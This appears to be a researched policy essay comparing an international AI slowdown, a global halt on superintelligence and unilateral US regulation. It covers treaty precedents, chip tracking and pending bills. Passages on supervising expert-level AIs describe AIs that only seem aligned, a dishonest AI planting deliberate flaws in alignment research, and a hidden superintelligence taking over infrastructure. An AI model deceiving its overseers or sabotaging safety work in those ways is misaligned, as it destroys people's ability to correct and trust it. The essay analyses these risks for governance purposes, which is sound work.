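It is also unclear whether governments could slow algorithmic progress much. One critic imagines an Indian company that quietly makes its model smarter and publishes a vague paper about a smoother user experience. By the time an understaffed American agency raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, the president has to decide whether to threaten other leaders over a worrying score on a technical test. The critic doubts that this kind of enforcement could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather regulate chips and factories, which are physical objects that governments can count.

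The authors had hoped that publishing discoveries would help slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can use at once. But researchers like to publish, and the first company to use an idea still gains something. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulation. Plan A therefore relies on officials for a task that is much harder than tracking chips.

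### How far a covert project could get

The paper examines a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station, working out how much power it would need, how China would smuggle in the chips and how quickly the research would go. Even with competent preparation starting a year before the deal, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had when the deal began. The paper estimates about a 10% chance that the project would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040.

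The first doubt concerns the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute. Fewer than half of those chips appear in indictments and press investigations. Many chips evidently disappear from sales records once the first buyer resells them, which makes 98.5% look optimistic.

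The smuggling estimate doesn't refute it, however. The smugglers were evading American export controls, and China could declare many of those chips to inspectors if it signed a deal. The total is also less than half of the 1.5 million in the authors' median case, so that case already allows for more smuggling.

The percentages also refer to different totals. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection, but the authors' detailed estimate is that a Chinese diversion effort could get between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of the world total would be 15% of China's. The world share is the right measure for judging whether a covert project could overtake everyone else, but American negotiators might feel differently about a partner that was hiding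 15% of its chips than about one hiding 1.5%.

Some readers also find the covert project implausibly slow. In the racing scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2031, so the pause begins only about a year before it would otherwise arrive. Yet the covert project needs more than ten years to do what looks like one year of work, even though the world's best research is free online. Limited compute explains part of the delay. If compute alone set the pace, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would take 30 years to do one year's work. Published algorithms shorten that time. Chips that wear out and are hard to replace would lengthen it, as would the monitoring that keeps the project from using the legal expert-level AIs for its research.

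However, research doesn't slow in strict proportion to compute, and a few good ideas could save years. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they remain quite uncertain. The 10% is their best guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Kokotajlo replies more generally that anyone who thinks a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years on a small share of the world's chips should also think the leading companies, with vastly more chips, could do it in a few months. Assumptions that make a covert project look more dangerous therefore make the present race look more dangerous too. This is a good argument against preferring the race to Plan A, but it doesn't show that Plan A would work. If small amounts of compute were enough to reach superintelligence, both might end badly.

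### Using expert-level AIs and learning to trust them

The plan does not assume that the first expert-level AIs will be aligned. Until people can trust them, the AIs would work under guard and constant supervision. The authors expect these arrangements to contain human-level AIs but not a superintelligence. The arrangements would have to be much better than those that failed in the Hugging Face case.

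Some readers think controlling AIs at the planned capability level is hopeless. One compared a million such AIs to a million digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann and predicted that no amount of regulation or transparency would keep them within human political control. The authors' answer is to pause at a lower level if the safeguards work only for weaker AIs. This protects people, but weaker AIs will be less help with alignment, and the pause is meant to get that help.

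Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A fails, it will most likely be because regulators approved a dangerous AI that they believed was safe, probably in the first years, when they have the least experience. People at MIRI have told him much the same thing, but they are more pessimistic. They expect decision-makers to approve AIs that only seem aligned, long before anyone has honest expert-level ones. Public logs and rival companies eager to point out each other's faults should reduce the risk. Kokotajlo grants that they can't remove it, and says that someone who is really afraid of such mistakes should prefer a complete shutdown.

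If the AIs can be put to work, alignment research goes through two stages. In the first, researchers do fairly ordinary science. They change how they train a model and see how its behaviour changes, and they look inside it to find out what it is thinking. They can also redesign it to reason in readable English. Present models mostly do this already, but a design that passed on its thoughts in an unreadable form might be several times more efficient, so a company in a race would be tempted to switch. Under Plan A, the company could accept the inefficiency because it would have ten times as much compute in a year or two.

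Kokotajlo hopes this stage would produce AIs that are honest in every situation anyone has tested. They might still fail in a new one, and nobody could be sure that the AIs they designed would be honest. In the second stage, huge numbers of these AIs would look for something more dependable, perhaps a new kind of AI that allows mathematical proofs about its behaviour. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could manage this alone in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few.

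The difficulty is ensuring that the AI is honest. A dishonest AI might hand in alignment research that looked good but contained a deliberate flaw, and researchers cannot test it by building a superintelligence to see what happens. The second stage therefore depends on the first, in which people still have to catch the faults using their own judgement. Nobody has tried either stage with AIs of this ability. When Rodriguez asked whether alignment could be solved with enough time, Kokotajlo said it probably could, if governments carried out Plan A really well. Overall, he thinks it won't be solved in time.

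The plan carries a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, and Kokotajlo likens it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He still recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Publishing research that nobody can take back

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the project wants companies to publish their research and also to protect themselves much better against hackers. The commenter took the plausible arguments for both as a sign of how uncertain everyone is about the right policy. People this uncertain should choose measures they can reverse, but a government could not undo the publication of ten years of AI research. Another commenter worried that people would use published techniques to improve models that anyone can already download.

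Kokotajlo points out that American companies' security is poor and assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets most of their algorithms, so publication would give away less than it seems. But the plan also calls for data centres that can resist a hostile state. Once those existed, a company could keep its methods secret if the law allowed it, so publishing them would be a real concession. Publication would also help many others besides the Chinese government, including criminals and small states without good spies.

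The obvious alternative is to keep the research secret and let each country's officials watch the other's laboratories, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for leaks. This would slow the spread of ideas considerably. But one participant in the discussion pointed out that if a laboratory discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, the American and Chinese governments would both know about it and be better able than anyone else to use it in secret. The deal would then depend on each trusting the other not to. Kokotajlo adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to tighter rules if there is political will for them and someone finds a way to limit the harm.

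The sealed auditing device lies between the two. It would let a rival's AIs search all the activity in a data centre and report only whether anyone had broken the rules. If engineers can make it work, it would give governments most of the enforcement benefits of publication without spreading the algorithms. It would do less than publication for outside scientists trying to improve alignment and for citizens who want to know what values a company has given its AI. How much to publish could therefore depend on which danger looks worse at the time.

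### If the deal breaks down

The authors estimate about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or become seriously degraded by 2040, so what happens afterwards is as important as how the deal works. In Kokotajlo's example, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only a month in 2033 because of the chips built in the meantime.

The plan's safeguard is called mutually assured compute destruction. New chips could be designed to stop working without a regular code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's data centres, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Seizing them would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia. Canada might well refuse to host them, but Kokotajlo expects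 some countries would welcome the money and influence. He recommends using both methods because politicians may distrust a technical switch and dislike putting data centres abroad.

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would deter anyone. A country that launches nuclear missiles can expect retaliation, but one that breaks the AI agreement might not, because its rival would lose its own data centres in the exchange and might prefer to save its economy. The threat becomes less believable as economies come to depend on AI, which happens very quickly under this plan.

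Kokotajlo replies that destroying the chips is supposed to cause economic damage. If it did little damage, governments would threaten it over tariffs. They would do it only to stop something they feared more than the damage, such as a rival about to gain total control. He accepts that the deterrent could still fail. A new American president might announce that alignment was nearly solved and order companies to go ahead. Other governments might half believe this and be unwilling to ruin their economies over a danger they thought probably wasn't real. If the president was wrong, the deterrent would have failed when it was needed. Kokotajlo still prefers this arrangement to the present race, because scientists would have had several more years to study the problem and criticise the plans.

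Davidson would rather remove the temptation to break the deal by having governments ban new data centres while letting software improve. If the deal failed, there would be no stock of extra chips, and countries that wanted to race would have to build them first, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers the original plan. He argues that more compute would make it possible to use safer but less efficient AI, and would support the economic growth that makes the slowdown attractive. He also argues that new kinds of AI are more likely to break alignment techniques than larger versions of familiar ones.

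His other reason is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. This is true, but it also counts against his own plan, which allows some algorithmic progress and publishes all of it. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly the number of chips they had in 2029, but they and everyone else would still know everything learned since. Some of that knowledge would be about alignment, and Kokotajlo relies on this when he says that a failed deal would be no worse than no deal. Whether he is right depends on whether methods for making AI safe had advanced further during the deal than methods for making it powerful.

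### Forecast, recommendation and the handover

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the plan and helped to improve it, objects to its genre. In his essay *Selective Optimism*, he calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which events the authors want people to aim for and which they included for realism. Many readers had the same trouble. For example, they could not tell whether the authors recommend paying foreigners a smaller dividend than Americans. The authors don't recommend this. They would like the payments to become equal in the long run, but think a real government would favour its own citizens.

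Kokotajlo admits that the text could have been clearer. He intends everything in it as a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted the main recommendations, which are listed in a supplement. Knowing this helps, but a reader who sees the plan succeed after a long series of events may still not notice how many of them were lucky guesses about other people's behaviour. Ngo also disliked the emphasis on a race with China. Kokotajlo now largely agrees, and says that the United States should have regulated its own companies first.

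Ngo would prefer a slower handover to the AIs than the one in the scenario, and the authors say they would too. Alexander explains that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover only because it suits the narrative. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

This answers the objection to the last step, from trusted AIs to superintelligence, but it is less convincing for the step before, when governments give AIs the final say over their nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue as long as alignment remains unsolved. But until the handover, the deal can still collapse and a covert project can still catch up. Alexander wants the AIs in charge of the missiles because that would end such dangers. The governments would therefore be deciding whether to trust the AIs while they still had strong reasons to hurry.

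## A global halt on superintelligence

A global halt is an international ban on developing more capable AI until people judge it safe to resume. Plan A, a slowdown, also begins with a stop, but after about six months governments start raising the limit on AI ability until AIs match top human experts, then rely on those AIs to solve alignment. A halt keeps the limit where it is, so people can go on using the AI they already have but cannot count on a stronger one to do the alignment research.

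Supporters of a halt disagree about how long it should last. *AI 2040*'s shutdown option, Plan S, would last at least a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes variants that would resume development under different conditions, such as progress in alignment, working lie detectors or more intelligent humans. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, favours stopping for at least three to five years and then developing AI much more slowly than under Plan A, which is close to a slowdown with a late start. MIRI wants governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades.

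In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published an earlier proposal of this kind, *A Narrow Path*. It would prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments built international institutions to oversee AI, and only later allow powerful AI under their control.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most developed plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues say the ban must cover everyone because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries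 would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could legally train it again, although people could still use it. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and a limit that is too high could be fatal.

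Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones with much the same methods as in Plan A. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take two years to reach the upper training limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The owner of a small legal cluster could therefore carry out a training run that needed approval without getting it, and inspectors would need a tip-off to find out.

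The draft also restricts research, which Plan A would mostly leave open and even have published. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run at the lower limit would match one at the upper limit after a little more than four years, and governments would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. An approach other than deep learning might need far less still.

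The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Permitted medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of illegal research. The ban is a serious answer to the fear that someone will discover a much more efficient algorithm, but it is harder to enforce than the chip limits because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a small legal cluster.

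Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. The coalition could then add sanctions and visa bans. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to disrupting the project, possibly through sabotage or an attack. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The authors expect nearly all countries to follow the United States and China.

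The ban has no expiry date. The authors leave the conditions for lifting it open to debate, but suggest:

- an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

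### What the halt would cost

The authors admit that a halt would have large drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. A government could also abuse its powers to watch researchers and centralise computing. The authors reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a persuasive argument against the race, but a less persuasive one against a well-run slowdown, which would also try to prevent that outcome while policing research less strictly.

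Because political will is lacking, they propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as support grows.

Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce. The authors thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. They wanted to stop before anyone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research. A team with legal access to such an AI could use it to search for illegal algorithms, so governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as training, and this requires more invasive inspection. A year later, METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI, so a halt adopted now would probably need limits on using the strongest models.

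### Why stop instead of slowing down

The case for a halt over a slowdown has four premises:

1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably be misaligned.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one.
3. Stronger AIs cannot be relied on to solve alignment.
4. A halt can last long enough for people to find a safe way forward.

Many supporters of Plan A accept that present methods are inadequate and that dangerous models may be hard to recognise, which is why they want to pause at a level they think safeguards can contain. Scher and colleagues would stop well below that level. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power. This is a strong argument against racing, but it does not show whether a halt or a slowdown is better, since both aim to lower the risk and either could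 fail.

The main disagreement is about using stronger AI to help with alignment. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Nate Soares of MIRI writes, "Humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers." Soares suspects that the honest answer from such research would be to back away from superintelligence altogether, and that people would press on regardless. They would have spent years and a great deal of money on a programme meant to end in superintelligence, and they would easily believe an AI that told them what they hoped to hear.

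Scher and colleagues add that AIs weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve alignment. Stronger ones would have a better chance, but building them brings more of the danger that the research is meant to remove. People would also have to know that the AIs were either aligned or under control, and the authors think both are unlikely. They allow that the approach might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they regard relying on it as an irresponsible gamble.

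Soares's objection also applies to the end of a halt. Somebody must eventually decide that alignment methods are good enough, and scientists can agree on a wrong answer without any help from AI. But under a halt, the people deciding would have more time and no ceiling due to rise next year, and development would stay banned until someone made a convincing case for resuming it. A slowdown requires such judgements repeatedly, about many models from many companies. Lifland prefers Plan A but grants that the first phase of a halt is simpler and so harder to get wrong.

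It is less clear what people would do with the extra decades. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed using them to make people more intelligent, perhaps raising the whole population's IQ by 45 points (three standard deviations). One of *AI 2040*'s authors replied that this was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. The author also doubted that intelligence would make people more careful, since many of those racing to build superintelligence are already very clever. The reader answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced, but neither could offer much evidence.

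Without stronger AI or smarter people, alignment would depend on researchers much like today's, working with today's models. They might succeed in 30 years. But Lifland points out that if a halt collapsed after three years, it would have produced much less alignment research than three years of Plan A.

### How long arms agreements last

The main argument against a halt is that it could collapse. *AI 2040* argues that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly fall apart within a decade or so and restart the race. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander points to two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow and to the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, none of which lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, is a useful comparison because it has lasted.

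| Agreement | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 1994–2009 | Ran its full 15 years; its successor took effect 14 months later |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired three years later |
| Iran nuclear deal | From January 2016 | The United States left in May 2018, and Iran later broke the limits |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | From 1970 | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea left in 2003 |

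A halt could outlast several American presidents, as nuclear arms control has. Washington and Moscow began limiting their arsenals together in the 1970s, and the two START treaties covered most of three decades. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes more than five decades of largely successful cooperation, in which political commitment survived periods of friction at key moments.

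New START ended badly, however. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. According to the Indian military think tank CENJOWS (2026), Russia's suspension ended the inspections and notifications, and when the treaty expired, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no working verification system for the first time since 1972. Replacing such a treaty takes time. A year before the expiry, the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* noted that even New START had been hard to negotiate in a year, although both governments wanted it and had an earlier treaty to copy. If a halt on AI collapsed, a new race might be over before diplomats could negotiate a replacement.

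The Iran deal is a better guide to the danger of a quick collapse. President Trump withdrew while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He could do so alone because the deal was a political commitment that the US Senate had never ratified. Iran had agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, but by 2021 it was enriching to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. Critics of a halt on superintelligence fear that if it collapsed, development would likewise restart from a more dangerous position.

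The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up much better. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and American pressure also discouraged countries from building bombs. It also restricts the countries best able to defy it the least, because the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. A halt would require the United States and China to restrain themselves, as the parties to the START treaties did, and then get everyone else to hold back, as with non-proliferation.

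New START ended because of the conflict over Ukraine, and the Iran deal because of a change of president. Neither ended because inspectors had missed a secret arsenal. This supports Friedman's point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, that monitoring can show whether a country has kept its promises but cannot give it a reason to stay as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. The objection applies at least as strongly to a halt, which offers members less economic growth than Plan A in return for their restraint.

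The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China wants arms control for AI because American companies would obey the rules while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not. This would be a strong objection to an agreement based on good faith, but MIRI's draft assumes that each country expects the other to cheat, and gives both the means to check. If the inspections worked, a Chinese government that planned to cheat would have less to gain from signing.

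Nuclear treaties are also an imperfect guide because leaders could be far more tempted to cheat on a halt. A few dozen hidden warheads would not have given Moscow control of the world, but leaders might believe that a hidden superintelligence would give them that control. If they believed instead that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, they would have little reason to build one in secret. The stability of a halt therefore depends partly on how seriously current and future governments take misalignment.

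Lifland puts the risk that an international pause or slowdown would dissolve or become badly impaired at roughly 35 to 40% within five years. Friedman reports that *AI 2040* puts the risk for Plan A at about 48% within ten years. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 9% a year at first and below 4% a year later, which suggests that a deal becomes more stable if it survives its early years. Even if the lower rate continued, the deal would have only about a one in four chance of still working after 30 years. Lifland guesses that a halt would be somewhat less stable than Plan A, because better AI could help develop technology that holds a deal together. All these numbers are rough, and the AI Futures Project wants more serious study of several subjects, including the record of past agreements.

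### Removing or rationing the chips

If a halt collapses, the damage depends on what chips and chip factories countries still have. In *AI 2040*'s sketch of Plan S, chip factories continue to expand slowly, so countries would restart with more chips than they had when they stopped. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, also keeps existing chips. They admit that this would let a country break out quickly, whereas without the chips and the supply chain it might need a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using safe AI and governments would be more likely to sign.

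A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and dismantle chip production. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, along with the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the teams who know how to do the work. The reader estimates that if the deal failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading AIs again, giving diplomats time to revive the deal.

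But the factories and machines are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere, and Friedman warns that such countries have their own interests and bargaining power. Destroying their most valuable industries would also cause a huge stock market crash. The reader thinks that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30 to 50% as large, since investors could not be sure the initial pause would end. Another participant in the discussion objected that a pause that may end soon is much less alarming than blowing up the factories.

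Kokotajlo thinks dismantling the supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A, but he worries about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 of them would matter little under Plan A, because the legal projects would be far ahead, but under a halt no other project would be advancing. He imagines a world in 2040 where talks about restarting AI drag on while the hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. The project would then be a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow within a few more.

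*AI 2040* assumes that the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If the hidden chips were H100s, they would make up 0.05% of that total. If governments destroyed 99% of the legal stock, they would equal about 5% of the legal chips that remained.

The reader was less afraid of this. Two governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would probably not start a covert project. The reader put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70%, and expected bombing to follow. AI chips mostly fail after about five years of heavy use, and the project could not buy replacements. A secret superintelligence would also have few robots or data centres to take over, so it would have to build an industrial base that others could see.

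These are good reasons to doubt that a hidden cluster would win, but fear may not deter everyone. Another participant argued that each government would still gain an advantage from an AI slightly more powerful than the deal allowed. If both governments thought AI very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed it.

A less drastic variant severely limits the supply of chips but lets research continue. Someone who worked on *AI 2040* for months claimed in the same discussion that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If a race would take a year and the same relation holds for deeper cuts, stretching that year to 15 would take a cut of about 30-fold, and stretching it to 30 would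 take about 80-fold. If a tenfold cut made the explosion only 3.5 times slower, even 15 years would require a cut of nearly 150-fold.

The claim could therefore be true, but only with very severe rationing. The calculation is crude, and it leaves out any time gained before the explosion begins. An advantage of rationing is that officials would count chips rather than judge which ideas are dangerous. Its weakness is that algorithms would keep improving, so the permitted number of chips would become more dangerous each year unless governments kept reducing it.

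### What each added year is worth

The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends on the yearly chance of solving alignment and the yearly chance of collapse. A slowdown also carries a yearly chance that regulators approve a dangerous AI. If these yearly chances stay constant, the chance that people solve alignment before anything goes wrong is roughly the yearly chance of solving it divided by the sum of all three.

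Suppose either deal has a 4% chance of collapsing each year. If researchers under a halt have a 2% chance a year of solving alignment and no risk of a fatal mistake, they succeed before the deal collapses about a third of the time. Now suppose expert-level AIs raise the chance of solving alignment to 10% a year but add a 5% chance a year of a fatal mistake. The slowdown then succeeds about 53% of the time. If Soares is right and most of the AIs' apparent solutions are wrong, the true rate of solving alignment might be only 3% a year, and the slowdown would succeed 25% of the time, less often than the halt. These numbers are only an illustration, but changing how useful the AIs are can reverse the ranking.

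If the halt's risk of collapse were 1% a year instead of 4%, researchers with the same 2% chance would succeed before it collapsed about two-thirds of the time. Lifland says that if the risk of collapse were very low, the two plans would be close in value, and the halt might be better. Even then, he would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would still threaten people during the halt.

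Past treaties give at least a rough idea of how often agreements collapse, but nobody has a comparable record for alignment. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but might not be enough. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that honest expert-level AIs could solve alignment in a few years.

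## Plans that one government could carry out alone

Governments may never agree on a halt or a slowdown, and if they do, the negotiations could take longer than the time left before superintelligence. Meanwhile, a government acting alone can impose binding rules on its own companies, take over AI development in the hope of getting far enough ahead to proceed with some caution, or threaten to sabotage any foreign project that comes close to superintelligence. People often conflate these options, but a government could regulate its companies without attacking anyone, or threaten sabotage without owning a laboratory. Some plans do combine them, such as *AI 2040*'s Plan B, "fight China", which includes both a national project and sabotage.

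### What the law requires so far

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

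California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers and share internal risk assessments with the state in confidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described these requirements before the bill passed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

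Congress has passed no such law. The main bill before it is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Companies would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government could also halt the deployment of a dangerous model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The bill grew out of a discussion draft. Under that draft, auditors would visit every six months with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion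 Draft*).

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked in October 2026. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No incident so far has done harm on that scale, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out, so officials would have to convince a judge that unprecedented harm was imminent.

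| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | The Commission |
| SB 53, California | In force | None required | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, New York | Starts in January 2027 | None required | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Independent verification organisations | The federal government |
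| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, finds Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it gives officials almost no power to write further rules and a narrower emergency shutdown power. He prefers the draft's terms for evaluators, who would work with a company continuously and see more of its information. In defence of the narrow shutdown power, he also says that a president could use a broad one against a company he disliked. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June export controls forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly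 three weeks. The export controls also show that the federal government can already stop a leading model without a new AI law.

Both proposals would override some state laws. An executive order of December 2025 had already directed federal agencies to challenge state rules they considered onerous, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's draft would give up important state laws in return for transparency and little enforcement. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has promised to revise the wording so that states keep more of a role, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Both proposals have little time left, because bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.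 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

### Rules that would slow development

The laws and bills above would give governments more information about what companies are doing, but none of them limits how fast AI improves. An intelligence explosion would happen inside a company, among models it hadn't released. A model that made research ten times faster would worry anyone concerned about superintelligence, but it wouldn't put 50 lives at immediate risk, so a judge would have no grounds to block it under Anthropic's draft. Halting deployment might also come too late if the company was already using the model for its own research. Cimino says that Dario Amodei's ideas about pacing development are so new that Anthropic is still working out whether they can become law.

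Which companies a plan covers also matters. The June discussion draft applied its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory that tried to build superintelligence without first selling any products would not face those duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published framework would also cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That addition closes most of the gap.

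Kokotajlo suggests slowing research directly by requiring a company to use 80% of its compute to serve customers and only 20% for research, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If a company now uses 60% of its compute for research, the rule would cut its research compute to a third. On the AI Futures Project's estimate of how research compute affects an intelligence explosion, that cut would make one about 2.4 times slower, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take more than two. This is a much longer delay than the two months that *AI 2040*'s Plan C+ requires. Inspectors would only have to check how the company divides its chips. But companies keep buying chips, and a company that tripled its stock could do research at full speed again.

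### Regulating first and inviting China to follow

Domestic law can also prepare for a treaty. Richard Ngo argues that a verifiable treaty would be much more robust if it built on each country's existing regulation. He expects AI to frighten politicians well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans remember social media companies censoring them, Democrats distrust the entrepreneurs who own AI companies, and Chinese leaders want to keep control of their population. If he is right, the American and Chinese governments will have their own reasons for caution, and a treaty would only have to coordinate restrictions they already wanted. A deal designed from the top could help a leader consolidate power at home.

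The Iran nuclear deal supports part of this argument, since President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 without Congress and could not have repealed a law that way. But a president can fail to enforce a law, and the transparency and auditing duties in the June discussion draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Ngo's argument also depends on timing. He expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military, so voters would have several elections in which to react. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. On that schedule, there might be no time to pass a domestic law, see how it works and then negotiate.

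Kokotajlo has nevertheless come to favour the same order, in which the United States regulates first and then invites China to match its rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This weakens the usual objection that a country restraining itself gives its rival the lead, but doesn't remove it. A Chinese company could still catch up with what the Americans had already built, and would then have to make its own discoveries. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed halt, thought catching up would take only about six months. Regulating first therefore leaves a limited period in which China can decide whether to join.

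Reporting rules would be useful even without China's cooperation. The AI Futures Project's early advice to the US government gave two main priorities: building situational awareness and preparing to coordinate with adversaries. A government that doesn't know how fast its own companies are progressing is poorly placed to ask another government to accept a limit.

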